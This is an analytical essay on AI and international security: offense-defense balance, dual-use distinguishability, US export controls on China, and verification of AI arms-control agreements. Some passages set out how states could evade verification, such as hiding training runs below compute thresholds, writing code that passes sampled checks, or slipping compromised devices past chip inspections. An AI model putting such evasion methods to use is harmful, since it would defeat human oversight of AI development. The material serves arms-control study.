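Drones have helped both attackers and defenders. Fearon notes that they helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russia. An article in War on the Rocks (2019) asked whether AI applications such as drone swarms would prove more useful for attack or defense. In *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, published before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, T. X. Hammes (2021) argued that defenders would benefit more.

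Fearon guesses that AI will favor defense once more than one state has it. Attackers who want territory have to cross open ground, where better sensors and more accurate weapons can find and hit them. Drones can also help attackers by striking the defender's guns, but Fearon sees no reason why better targeting should help with that more than it helps defenders hit exposed troops. Before 1914, Foch guessed that rifles would favor attack, and he was wrong because attacking troops were similarly exposed.

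The war in Ukraine also shows that hitting a target and taking land are different tasks. Ukrainian forces smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields there, which no trench line could have prevented. In Mexico, drone attacks by drug cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite. Drones may therefore make it easier to hurt an enemy but harder to conquer one. This favors defense if the definition counts only territory, though a government worried about surprise attacks on its air bases could reasonably conclude that drones favor attack.

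Biddle's theory is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from either war. If tactics matter more than equipment, Azerbaijan may have won partly because its enemy was badly prepared for drones, and a better-prepared defender might have done well against the same aircraft.

Taiwan is probably the most important case for the United States and China. An invasion fleet would have to cross about 100 miles of water while exposed to AI-guided weapons, which ought to help the defenders. But Fearon points out that China could also use better targeting to disable American forces in the region at the start of an attack, and that American bases there are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. He recommends protecting conventional missiles the way states protect nuclear ones, by putting them on submarines, bombers and mobile launchers. AI could thus favor either side in the same campaign,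 depending on whether the defenders had dispersed their forces before it began.

Hacking could make rivals more cautious. A general who suspects that an enemy has hacked his computers cannot be sure that a complicated plan will work. Fearon thinks that if both sides had this doubt, it could make peace slightly more likely, since the attacker usually has to start the complicated operation. If only one side could penetrate the other's systems, it would have a strong reason to attack while the advantage lasted.

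### Choosing to build defenses

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Coercive Cooperation* that states could choose the balance between attack and defense, which all these predictions treat as outside their control. He expects advanced AI to make it possible to design and produce complex systems on an enormous scale. Rivals could use that capacity to build defenses so strong that neither could conquer the other. They would not have to stop competing immediately, because the factories and engineers that now serve the arms race could switch to defensive weapons and inspection equipment.

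Drexler gives each side 95 points if both choose defense. If only one seeks domination, it gains 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek domination, each could get 100 or −100, which averages zero if the odds are even. He thinks informed, rational states that trusted each other would choose defense. In his view, states don't choose it mainly because they do not believe it is feasible.

With those payoffs, however, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state does five points better by seeking domination than by choosing defense if its rival has chosen defense, and much better if its rival has not. Drexler's defenses would help by changing the payoffs. Suppose they worked well enough that a state seeking domination against a defensive rival gained only 50 and the rival lost only 20. The game would become a stag hunt, and each state would have reason to choose defense if it were at least 31%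 confident that the other would.

Drexler names three obstacles that make cooperation difficult to reach: governments may not know it is an option, their military institutions are built around winning, and they fear that a rival will exploit any move toward cooperation. He proposes that a government that sees the benefits should press its rival to cooperate, mostly by warning that an arms race would endanger both. The rival may doubt that the warning is well meant, particularly if the government giving it is ahead in AI.

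A more basic objection is that a large defense can protect an attacker from retaliation, as Jervis argued about city defenses. Suppose two states each have 200 nuclear warheads, and one builds a shield that stops 90% of incoming missiles. If its rival launched all 200 warheads, 20 would get through, which would still be a catastrophe. But if the shielded state struck first and destroyed 90% of the rival's warheads, the rival would have only 20 left to retaliate with, and the shield would stop all but two, a risk that a reckless government might accept.

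Drexler proposes shifting to defense in small steps, with AI-assisted inspection and weapons with tightly limited abilities. Small steps would help if both sides built their defenses at about the same pace, but the country with better AI could probably build faster. The plan is attractive to arms makers because their factories could easily switch from attack to defense, but this would also let a state switch back.

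Missile submarines and software fixes carry less of this danger. A repaired flaw in a program such as curl protects both Chinese and American users if they install the fix. But a government could repair its own systems and not disclose the flaws it had found in its rival's. That would make it harder to attack without reducing its ability to attack others.

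## Whether threatening AI can be told apart from harmless AI

A government that only repairs its own software looks the same from outside as one that also keeps a secret list of flaws in its rival's software. Offense-defense distinguishability, the second of Jervis's variables, is low here, so the rival learns little about the government's motives.

A rival's choices reveal its motives only to the extent that greedy states and security seekers would choose differently. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is greedy at 40%, as in the earlier missile example, and then sees the rival build a huge data center. If 90% of greedy states and 90% of security seekers would build one, the estimate stays at 40%. Now suppose there were a purely offensive kind of AI that 80% of greedy states would build but only 20% of security seekers would. Seeing the rival build it would raise the estimate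 to 73%, and seeing that the rival had not built it would lower the estimate to 14%. In the missile example, restraint was the safer choice when the estimate was below 25%, so seeing that the rival had not built this AI could be enough to justify holding back.

### Three distinctions

Discussions of AI often mix up three distinctions: offensive from defensive, military from civilian, and work on capability from work on safety.

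A model that finds flaws in software is hard to classify as offensive or defensive, because a defender can run it on its own code and an attacker can run the same model on someone else's. Jervis asked which side the tank helped more, but for this model the answer changes with how quickly defenders repair the flaws.

Dual-use distinguishability is how easily an outside state can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. Knowing whether an AI system is military, however, is not enough to tell whether it is dangerous. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) gives the example of a model that helps doctors make diagnoses, which an army could adapt to decide which wounded soldiers to treat first. That military system would threaten nobody, whereas a software company's hacking model could do a rival great harm even though it is civilian.

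The remaining distinction is between making AI more capable and making it safer. In *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis’ Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Alex Ray takes Jervis's four worlds and replaces offense with capability and defense with safety. Capability here means the power to take strategically important actions with AI, and safety means that the AI stays under control and does not threaten a catastrophe. Ray applies the scheme to organizations, such as AI companies.

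| | Investing in capability brings the advantage | Investing in safety brings the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell which an organization is doing** | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but rivals may avoid conflict |
| **Outsiders can tell** | No security dilemma, and outsiders get a warning | Doubly stable |

Ray thinks that if the analogy holds, we live in the doubly dangerous world. Researchers often use very similar methods and experiments for both kinds of work, so an observer may not be able to tell which one a laboratory favors. Ray also finds it hard to describe a world in which safety gives a real advantage, because an organization that only seems careful can attract the same recruits, partners and public support as one that is. Ray calls the comparison "neat and interesting but not really a valuable strategic insight".

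The analogy is weakest where it treats safety as a kind of defense. Fortifications protect a state from its rival, but safety research protects both of them from accidents caused by the state's own AI. It does nothing to stop the rival's hackers, and an AI that reliably follows orders may be a better weapon than one that does not. A government that saw its rival spending heavily on safety could worry less about an accident, but it would learn little about whether the rival meant to attack.

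### The dead zone

Most research on AI and arms control concerns the line between military and civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two properties of a technology determine how hard it is to limit by treaty.

One property is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military versions from its civilian ones. It can be judged by four features. The versions may differ in physical form, in how engineers develop them, and in where and how their owners deploy them, and converting one into the other may be slow enough for outsiders to notice. The other property is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated.

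Distinguishability determines how closely inspectors have to look, and integration determines how many unrelated secrets they might see. A technology falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone when its military and civilian versions look alike and it is in use everywhere. Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would then expose more than states are willing to show. The table gives Vaynman and Volpe's ratings of several technologies and their forecast for AI.

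| Technology | Military and civilian versions | Range of uses | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets, from 1970 | Look different | Narrow | Limits, with various kinds of checks |
| Satellites and orbital weapons, 1957–1970 | Look different | Narrow | A ban on strategic weapons in orbit, without inspections |
| Nuclear technology, from 1945 | Look alike | Narrow | Limits with intrusive inspections |
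| Airplanes, from 1903 | Look different | Wide | Limits with restricted inspections or none |
| Satellites and orbital weapons, from 1970 | Look alike | Wide | Nothing new, despite several attempts |
| AI (forecast) | Look alike | Wide | |

Peaceful nuclear technology is hard to tell from military technology from outside, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. In a 1963 estimate, American intelligence analysts warned that the early stages of a plutonium weapons program looked almost the same as a peaceful one. States still let international inspectors into their nuclear plants, partly because these inspections reveal little about anything else. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they recognized that inspections would also show Moscow that West Germany was not building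 a bomb.

A bomber does not look much like an airliner, so outsiders can usually tell them apart without going inside a factory. But armies use aircraft for so many purposes that inspectors could learn a great deal by accident. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe therefore restricted when and where inspectors could look.

Satellites moved from the easiest category for arms control to the hardest in about a decade. In 1966, American analysts thought the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide bombs in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did without inspections. Engineers then built spacecraft that could meet and dock, and a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans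 regarded as a civilian vehicle. By then both countries' armed forces also relied on satellites for much of their routine work. The Reagan administration concluded that inspections would reveal too much. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to resemble the later satellites. Most signs of a system's purpose would be in its code, and the same algorithms may run in weapons, warehouses and banks. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they add that AI may make other technologies harder to classify. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so a cargo vessel with AI navigation and a few hidden missile launchers could pass for an ordinary merchant ship. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, the combatants quickly turned commercial drones into weapons. Vaynman and Volpe think AI could cut some conversions from months to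 hours.

Their historical evidence fits the theory well, but it is weaker evidence about AI than the forecast suggests. They examined 24 weapons technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. They rate 23 cases as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral. But only five cases fall in the dead zone. One of these, biological weapons, did produce a treaty, though without any means of checking compliance. For another, motor vehicles, their summary lists no attempt at an agreement. In the other three, cyber weapons, drones and satellites, states considered limits and gave up.

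The study also leaves out technologies that improve weapons without being weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, yet Vaynman and Volpe's later chapter compares AI to electricity. They acknowledge that no treaty limits these enabling technologies, but explain that states had little to gain from limiting them. If AI carries a serious risk of disaster, states have more to gain from restraining it than they had from restraining electricity. The theory gives good reason to expect trouble with AI treaties, but no case in the study closely resembles AI.

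Hickey, who works at OpenAI, finds that the difficulty of telling threatening AI from harmless AI varies over a model's life. Outsiders can learn almost nothing about a model's purpose from its algorithms, and little more from its data. Computing power is the most promising thing to examine, but a cluster of chips that simulates the climate could also simulate a war. Outsiders may therefore be able to estimate how much AI a country can build without knowing what it is for. This would be enough to check a cap on all large training runs, much as a limit on numbers can work when offensive and defensive weapons look alike. However, both countries would also have to give up civilian benefits, which most arms treaties try to protect.

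### Making military AI look different

The line between military and civilian technology can also become clearer, as it did with rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space program. American intelligence had located the main sites by 1962 but could not reliably tell the two programs apart. So when the two countries discussed freezing their missile forces in 1964, the United States asked to inspect space facilities as well as missile bases. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

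Military and civilian requirements for rockets then diverged. Missiles needed to survive an attack, so the two governments put them in hardened underground silos at remote sites. Space agencies wanted to lift heavier loads, so they built bigger liquid-fueled rockets and launched them from well-known sites above ground. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell missiles from space rockets. Washington stopped demanding such inspections, and later in the decade the superpowers agreed to limit their long-range missiles.

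Better spy satellites and the rough equality of the two arsenals also helped. But American satellites had found the Soviet launch sites before the failed talks, which supports Vaynman and Volpe's view that the rockets themselves had to change. They conclude that governments can choose to make a technology distinguishable, and propose that the leading AI states and companies form an "AI cartel" to do this for AI.

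Members of the cartel would have to make their military AI recognizable. They might embed a cryptographic watermark in every military system, run such systems on special chips, or develop them on networks cut off from civilian ones. They could also require military AI, but not civilian AI, to give reasons that a person can follow. Auditors would check that the required features were present and working. Military AI would remain legal, and members could keep competing to build it.

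Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons. Governments buy a lot of AI and could refuse to buy systems that broke the rules. When states negotiated the ban on chemical weapons, American chemical companies supported it partly because being shut out of regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. This part of the plan is plausible, since a military customer can require compliance in its contracts.

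Enforcement against governments would be harder. The cartel's members would deny military AI and security guarantees to countries that ignored the standards, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of nuclear exporters, withholds technology from countries that refuse safeguards. That might work against a small country that depends on a larger one for its weapons, but it would not work against the United States or China, which can build their own. Vaynman and Volpe also reject the idea of a single dominant country setting the rules, because AI has few bottlenecks that one country could control. If they are right, a cartel would also have less to withhold, especially while Chinese companies let anyone download their best models.

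A watermark also would not stop a government from quickly converting a civilian model to military use. Suppose two rival countries each register 100 marked military systems, and one of them also plans to turn an unmarked commercial model to military use in a crisis. Auditors could check all 200 marks and find nothing wrong, because a watermark identifies only the systems that carry it.

The work of fitting a civilian model into an army's systems may slow its conversion to military use more than any mark on the model. Hickey points out that the army has to connect the model to its weapons, test it in military conditions and make it work with older equipment. This work takes time and may be visible. But a model that attacks computer networks needs little of it, because it can reach its targets over the internet. The cartel would therefore be most useful for AI in missiles and drones, and least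 useful for hacking, where a rival has more reason to fear a civilian system.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that a watermark would also help only if a cheat could neither keep a secret advantage for long nor gain much from it, and if the first country to build AGI could not eliminate its rivals. They think these conditions are likely to hold because they expect the leading powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. But a government that expects AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage would have no reason to rely on a watermark.

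Other approaches avoid the question of what a model is for. In their 2023 article, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess. A government that finds a rival's AI agents in its power grid does not need to know whether a civilian laboratory trained them, but it may find them only after they have done damage. Hickey recommends limits on particular weapons, similar to the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors can count launchers without examining their software, though such limits would not cover most other uses of AI.

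### Export controls and China's political economy

Two countries can have the same technology but alarm foreign governments to very different degrees. Kot argues that the difference depends partly on each country's political economy, which theories about the technology alone leave out. The more a government can make private companies serve the state, and the more closely civilian and military industry are connected, the less foreign governments will trust claims that the country's technology is for civilian use.

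Kot tests this on American export controls. In the 1980s Washington sold China torpedoes and artillery-locating radar to strengthen it against the Soviet Union, so it hardly mattered whether a Chinese buyer was civilian or military. After the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, the United States stopped selling China arms but still wanted to trade, so it treated civilian buyers more generously than military ones. From 1996, for example, the most powerful computer an American company could sell without a license to a civilian customer in China was 3.5 times as powerful as the one it could sell to a military customer.

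That policy depended on the belief that American officials could tell the customers apart. That belief seemed reasonable in the 1990s, because China was giving private business more room and turning parts of its arms industry into commercial companies. As late as 2020, 97.9% of the $22.6 billion in controlled dual-use exports to China went without a license.

Under Xi Jinping, "military-civil fusion", a policy of sharing technology and resources between the military and civilian sectors, became a national strategy in China in 2016. This made it harder to believe that threatening AI can be told apart from harmless AI. Researchers identified 273 suppliers in a set of the Chinese military's AI contracts from 2020, and about 61% were private technology companies, many of them small and recently founded. But official figures from 2016 show that fewer than 3.5% of relevant civilian companies in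 China took part in military development and production, so the fusion was far from complete.

Washington's response is visible in the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that cannot receive certain American technology without a license. By April 2025, Russia had the most entries with 1,083, followed by China with 1,065 and the United Arab Emirates with 185. Kot used a language model to sort the Chinese entries by the official reason for listing.

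| Reason for listing | May 2019 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Military use in China | 132 | 712 |
| Diversion to Russia | 2 | 132 |
| Diversion to other countries | 48 | 139 |
| Human rights | 0 | 76 |

Military use accounts for about two-thirds of the increase. A company can easily evade a list of names by setting up a new company. Kot sees this as one reason the October 2022 chip controls applied to all buyers in China.

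A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 extends this approach beyond China's borders. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to stop customers from avoiding existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Because the requirement depends partly on the customer's nationality, it can apply even when the chips are in Malaysia and the work is harmless.

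American chip restrictions that cover civilian and military customers alike make sense if Washington cannot tell the two apart, but they also weaken the reasons for keeping civilian and military work separate. A Chinese company that turns down military contracts may lose access to American chips anyway, and Beijing has less to gain from separating the two sectors if Washington treats them as one.

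Kot acknowledges that the argument rests on one country's view of one rival and leaves out how China sees the United States. A more serious problem is that hostility might explain both the stricter controls and the belief that Chinese companies cannot be told apart from the army. Washington worries less about Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips than about China's progress, but Taiwan is also friendly, so the comparison cannot show that political economy made the difference.

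The 1990s offer some evidence for Kot's argument. Washington relaxed its controls on dual-use goods even as military relations with China worsened, particularly during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. If hostility alone determined the controls, they should have tightened. But American companies were also lobbying for sales, and European competitors would have made any sales they did not. Kot suggests comparing two periods with equal hostility but different distinguishability, but concedes that such periods may not exist.

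The Entity List is also an imperfect measure of fear. It began growing rapidly when the Trump administration listed the telecommunications company Huawei in May 2019, partly, in Kot's account, to put pressure on China in trade talks. Both governments still adjust such controls for reasons besides security. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delays until January 10, 2027 a rule that would extend restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, even though related companies are used to evade the list. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that on the same day, November 9, Beijing extended the suspension of its own ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organizations, as part of a deal reached in trade talks.

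### American companies and the Pentagon

China could ask the same questions about American AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it use AI in national security work (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In August 2026 it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to an internal portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Students and office workers use the same families of models. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle 2026) uses records from a lawsuit to describe how close the companies and the military have become.

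The United States scores high on Kot's measure of civil-military integration. Kot cites research that finds its mix of public and private defense innovation larger and more mature than China's, and notes that Chinese planners based military-civil fusion partly on the American model. If such integration justifies American suspicion of Chinese companies, it gives Beijing similar grounds to suspect American ones.

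The countries differ more in how far the state controls business. Kot's examples from China include ByteDance, TikTok's owner, where the government has a special "golden share" and a board seat at a subsidiary. American AI companies have private shareholders and can fall out of favor with the government. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was preparing in September 2026 to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. This suggests the companies are not simply arms of the state. But a Chinese general might care more that the Pentagon planned to replace one company's models so quickly, because that would mean the military does not depend on any single supplier's consent.

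The models soldiers use sometimes differ from the public ones. Vincent describes early deployments of frontier models tuned for the military. Documents that Sam Biddle (2026) obtained for *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* show that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Satellites could detect the silos and launch pads of the 1970s, but they could not detect this difference because it lies in a model's behavior. An inspector with access to both versions could look for it by giving each the same forbidden requests.

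## Whether limits on AI can be verified without exposing secrets

An inspector who tested a rival's military AI might find out whether it refuses fewer requests than the public version, but might also learn where it fails. A state that cares only about its own safety still has good reason to want such inspections. If it catches a violation early, it has time to respond, so it loses less by having kept to the limits and needs less confidence in its rival to agree to them. The rival also gains less from cheating if it is caught early.

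Good enough monitoring might even remove the need for trust. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that if a state would detect cheating at once, it does not matter whether its rival is greedy. That makes it puzzling that rivals so seldom let inspectors in.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman's explanation is the transparency-security trade-off, the problem that an inspection open enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets or weaknesses. Let d be the probability that the inspecting state detects cheating in a given period. More intrusive inspections raise d but also reveal more. An agreement can last only if

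d ≥ the lowest level that deters cheating

d ≤ the highest level that is safe for the inspected state

If deterring cheating takes a higher d than the inspected state can safely allow, no inspection will do.

Both limits come from a bargaining game. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a state will not cheat in secret if

(s + d × (1 − s)) × R ≥ s × G − k

Here s is the chance that a secret weapons program succeeds within the period, G is what success would be worth, k is what the program costs, and R is the reward for compliance, which the state loses if its program comes to light. A successful program always comes to light, because the state uses its new weapons to demand more. The inspected state is safe if

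A(d) + B ≤ T

A(d) is what the inspecting state could get by using what it has learned to attack or to win an arms race. B is what the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, and T is what peace is worth to both states together. If A(d) + B is greater than T, no division of the benefits can keep both states in the agreement.

Suppose a secret program costs 1, has a 10% chance of success and would bring a gain of 60, while the reward for compliance is 10. Deterring the program then requires d to be at least 44%. If T is 100, B is 35 and A(d) is 50 + 20d, inspection is safe as long as d is no more than 75%, so any d between 44% and 75% will work. If inspections revealed more, so that A(d) were 50 + 50d, they would be safe only up to 30%. That is below the 44% needed for deterrence, so the two states could not make a deal.

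Verification failed in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it had hidden such programs before, so the United States could not rely on watching from outside. A thorough inspection would have required entering Saddam Hussein's palaces and questioning the Special Security Office, which both concealed weapons programs and guarded Saddam. Washington was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams, so inspections could have exposed how he was protected. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

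The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how to verify their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, even though the missiles sat on mobile launchers that satellites could not track reliably. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. Negotiators later settled on narrower ones. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. The severity of the trade-off between verification and secrecy therefore depends partly on what leaders believe, and leaders who want a treaty may be quicker to decide that their secrets matter little. This makes it hard to tell how much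 the trade-off explains by itself.

States can verify limits without exposing secrets if they can count the weapons from outside. Between the world wars, battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance with the naval treaties. Checking limits on armies and air forces required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have seen how small its stocks of war material were.

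### Finding hidden data centers

Verifying a limit on AI requires showing both that declared uses of computing power follow the rules and that there are no large undeclared uses, a distinction drawn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The second needs separate proof because even perfect inspection of every known data center would not show whether a secret one exists.

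A secret data center with tens of thousands of chips is a large physical object, which makes it easier for inspectors to find than a piece of code. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorized data centers or training runs. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, some need its permission, and some depend on rules about the chips themselves.

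Chips are easiest to count at the factory. *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international registry of chip plants, powerful chips and large data centers. Inspectors would record each plant's output, track the chips to their buyers and later check that the buyers still had them. If the plants had shipped a million chips and inspectors could find only 960,000, the other 40,000 would be enough for a very large training run. A registry would miss chips that a country had stockpiled before the agreement began. Both the United States and China would also have to open their chip plants to inspectors.

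Employees could also expose a secret project by reporting it, giving inconsistent answers in interviews, or letting something slip to a foreign intelligence service. Baker and colleagues consider these methods fairly simple but cannot say how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. An American engineer could probably expose a secret project more easily than a Chinese engineer could. Coe and Vaynman report a similar imbalance in the Cold War, when the more open United States favored inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them.

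### Checking what a known data center has done

At a declared site, inspectors need to find out what the chips have been doing. In one method, the developer hands over a record of its work, preferably in a form that keeps its secrets, and a separate computing cluster that both sides trust reruns a sample to check that the results match. Power meters also help inspectors estimate how much computing the site has done in all. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the declared jobs and idle time add up to only 6.5 million, the inspectors will ask about the other 700,000.

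Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems with this method. A developer might write code that passes the sampled checks while doing something else. Inspectors also need to know how efficiently the chips should have run, because a cheater could claim that the computing time used for a secret job was lost to inefficiency. Nobody has yet built the trusted clusters.

The same building may hold other secrets. The most valuable are probably a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more dangerous when the restricted activity shares a site with unrelated secrets, so governments could keep large civilian training runs away from military work. The nuclear deal with Iran similarly gave inspectors wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants but did not provide for monitoring military bases.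 An AI agreement of this kind would be easier to sign, but military sites would be an obvious place to hide violations.

Another remedy is a third party that sees the secrets and reports only whether the state has complied. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how this might work. METR, an independent evaluator, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and it warned that much of the hidden evidence could support several interpretations.

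Anthropic therefore let an outsider see more than it would let its competitors see. A government would face a harder decision, because it would have to stake its security on a conclusion without seeing most of the evidence. Beijing is unlikely to take an American organization's word, and the Iraqi case shows how a rival can use an international inspectorate to spy.

### Hardware that reports or enforces limits

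A device could take over part of the inspector's job, as the sensor at the missile factory did. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed way to do this for AI. Each AI chip would be paired with a second processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The second processor would monitor the chip's work and could certify, for example, that the chip had not taken part in a training run above the agreed limit. A stricter version would block such a run. If someone tried to break into the enclosure, the device would disable itself.

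Each country would worry that the other had built a secret weakness into the device. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rivals review an existing design together, develop a new one jointly, or use two guarantee processors, one from each bloc. The device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed, so neither country would have to trust the other's processor. In their example, doubling the parts might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%. But both sides would still have to trust the enclosure, and methods for proving a physical barrier secure are less developed than those for software.

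The factory would also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, resident observers from each bloc, and detailed examination of about one in a thousand finished devices. If a cheater slips n compromised devices into production, the chance that examiners pick at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Compromised devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
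| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Random checks would therefore work well against secretly training a huge model, which takes thousands of devices, but would hardly help against the theft of a finished model, which may take only one compromised device. The table is also accurate only if examiners recognize the compromised devices they check.

Aarne and Petrie think governments could introduce a basic version of FlexHEGs fairly quickly but would need much longer to make it highly secure. Companies already sell chips with some of the necessary security features, but those features were designed to stop commercial attackers and were often rushed to market. A hostile government could spend far more than a commercial attacker on breaking them. FlexHEGs also do nothing about ordinary chips that a country has kept off the registry.

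### What is ready and what is not

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, propose six layers of verification. They think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Record what each chip does, for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but serious security problems remain |
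| Taps on the links between chips | Compare the data passing through with the declared work | Some could fit existing chips, but the strongest need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Check that the declared work adds up | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programs | Encourage staff to report violations | Ready to set up, with uncertain results |
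| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies | Simple and familiar, but people can lie |
| National intelligence | Search for violations of every kind | In use already, but hard for third parties to check |

The three layers that rely on people could offer some assurance now. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get around the three technical layers until research advances substantially. They outline a plausible answer to every obstacle they found, but many of the devices needed do not exist yet, and nobody has tested them against a government determined to cheat.

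Other researchers are also cautiously hopeful. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements. According to IAPS's summary, the researchers make pessimistic technical and political assumptions so that their conclusions are more robust. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. If the tools work as intended, they would weaken the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Until then, two governments that wanted a strict limit on AI development would have to rely mostly on spies, informants and inspectors.

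### When a limit on training misses the danger

A country could keep to a limit on training and still build a dangerous AI. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would prefer to judge whether each system is safe, but they think the science of AI safety is not yet good enough. They instead use limits on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a substitute.

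In December 2026 Anthropic gave reasons to doubt that training compute can stand in for capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that rules with a 10²⁶ threshold could miss some powerful models. He also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

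If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100 in training, a run of 10²⁶ operations would keep about 29,000 chips busy for 100 days. If better algorithms could produce the same model with a tenth of the computing, 2,900 chips would be enough. The smaller run would be much easier to hide from inspectors, and it is near the lower end of what Baker and colleagues want to oversee, which is the use of thousands of chips for several months.

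backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, called the news very bad for agreements that depend on verifying compute. One reply pointed out that "most" models need not include the strongest ones, which may have used considerably more. Another accepted that secret projects now looked easier and concluded that a pause could not last as long. These replies are compatible. A compute limit might still catch the most dangerous training runs today and miss them in a few years.

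Limits on computing may also slow progress in algorithms. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many algorithmic improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a much larger one four times as efficient. A country confined to small runs would gain less from such a technique and might not notice how good it was. But Davidson guesses that this effect does little to prevent AI from rapidly improving its own software, so the effect is a weak reason for confidence in a compute limit.

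The most direct response is to lower the limit. McCandlish said Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June 2026. A treaty with that threshold would cover more models, but inspectors would have to find smaller clusters and the threshold would have to keep falling.

Governments could instead cap each country's total computing capacity, which inspectors could check by counting chips, though the cap would also restrict civilian users. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option that the great powers had between the world wars. Banning all motor vehicles would have made limits on their armies easier to check, but it would also have meant giving up civilian cars and trucks.

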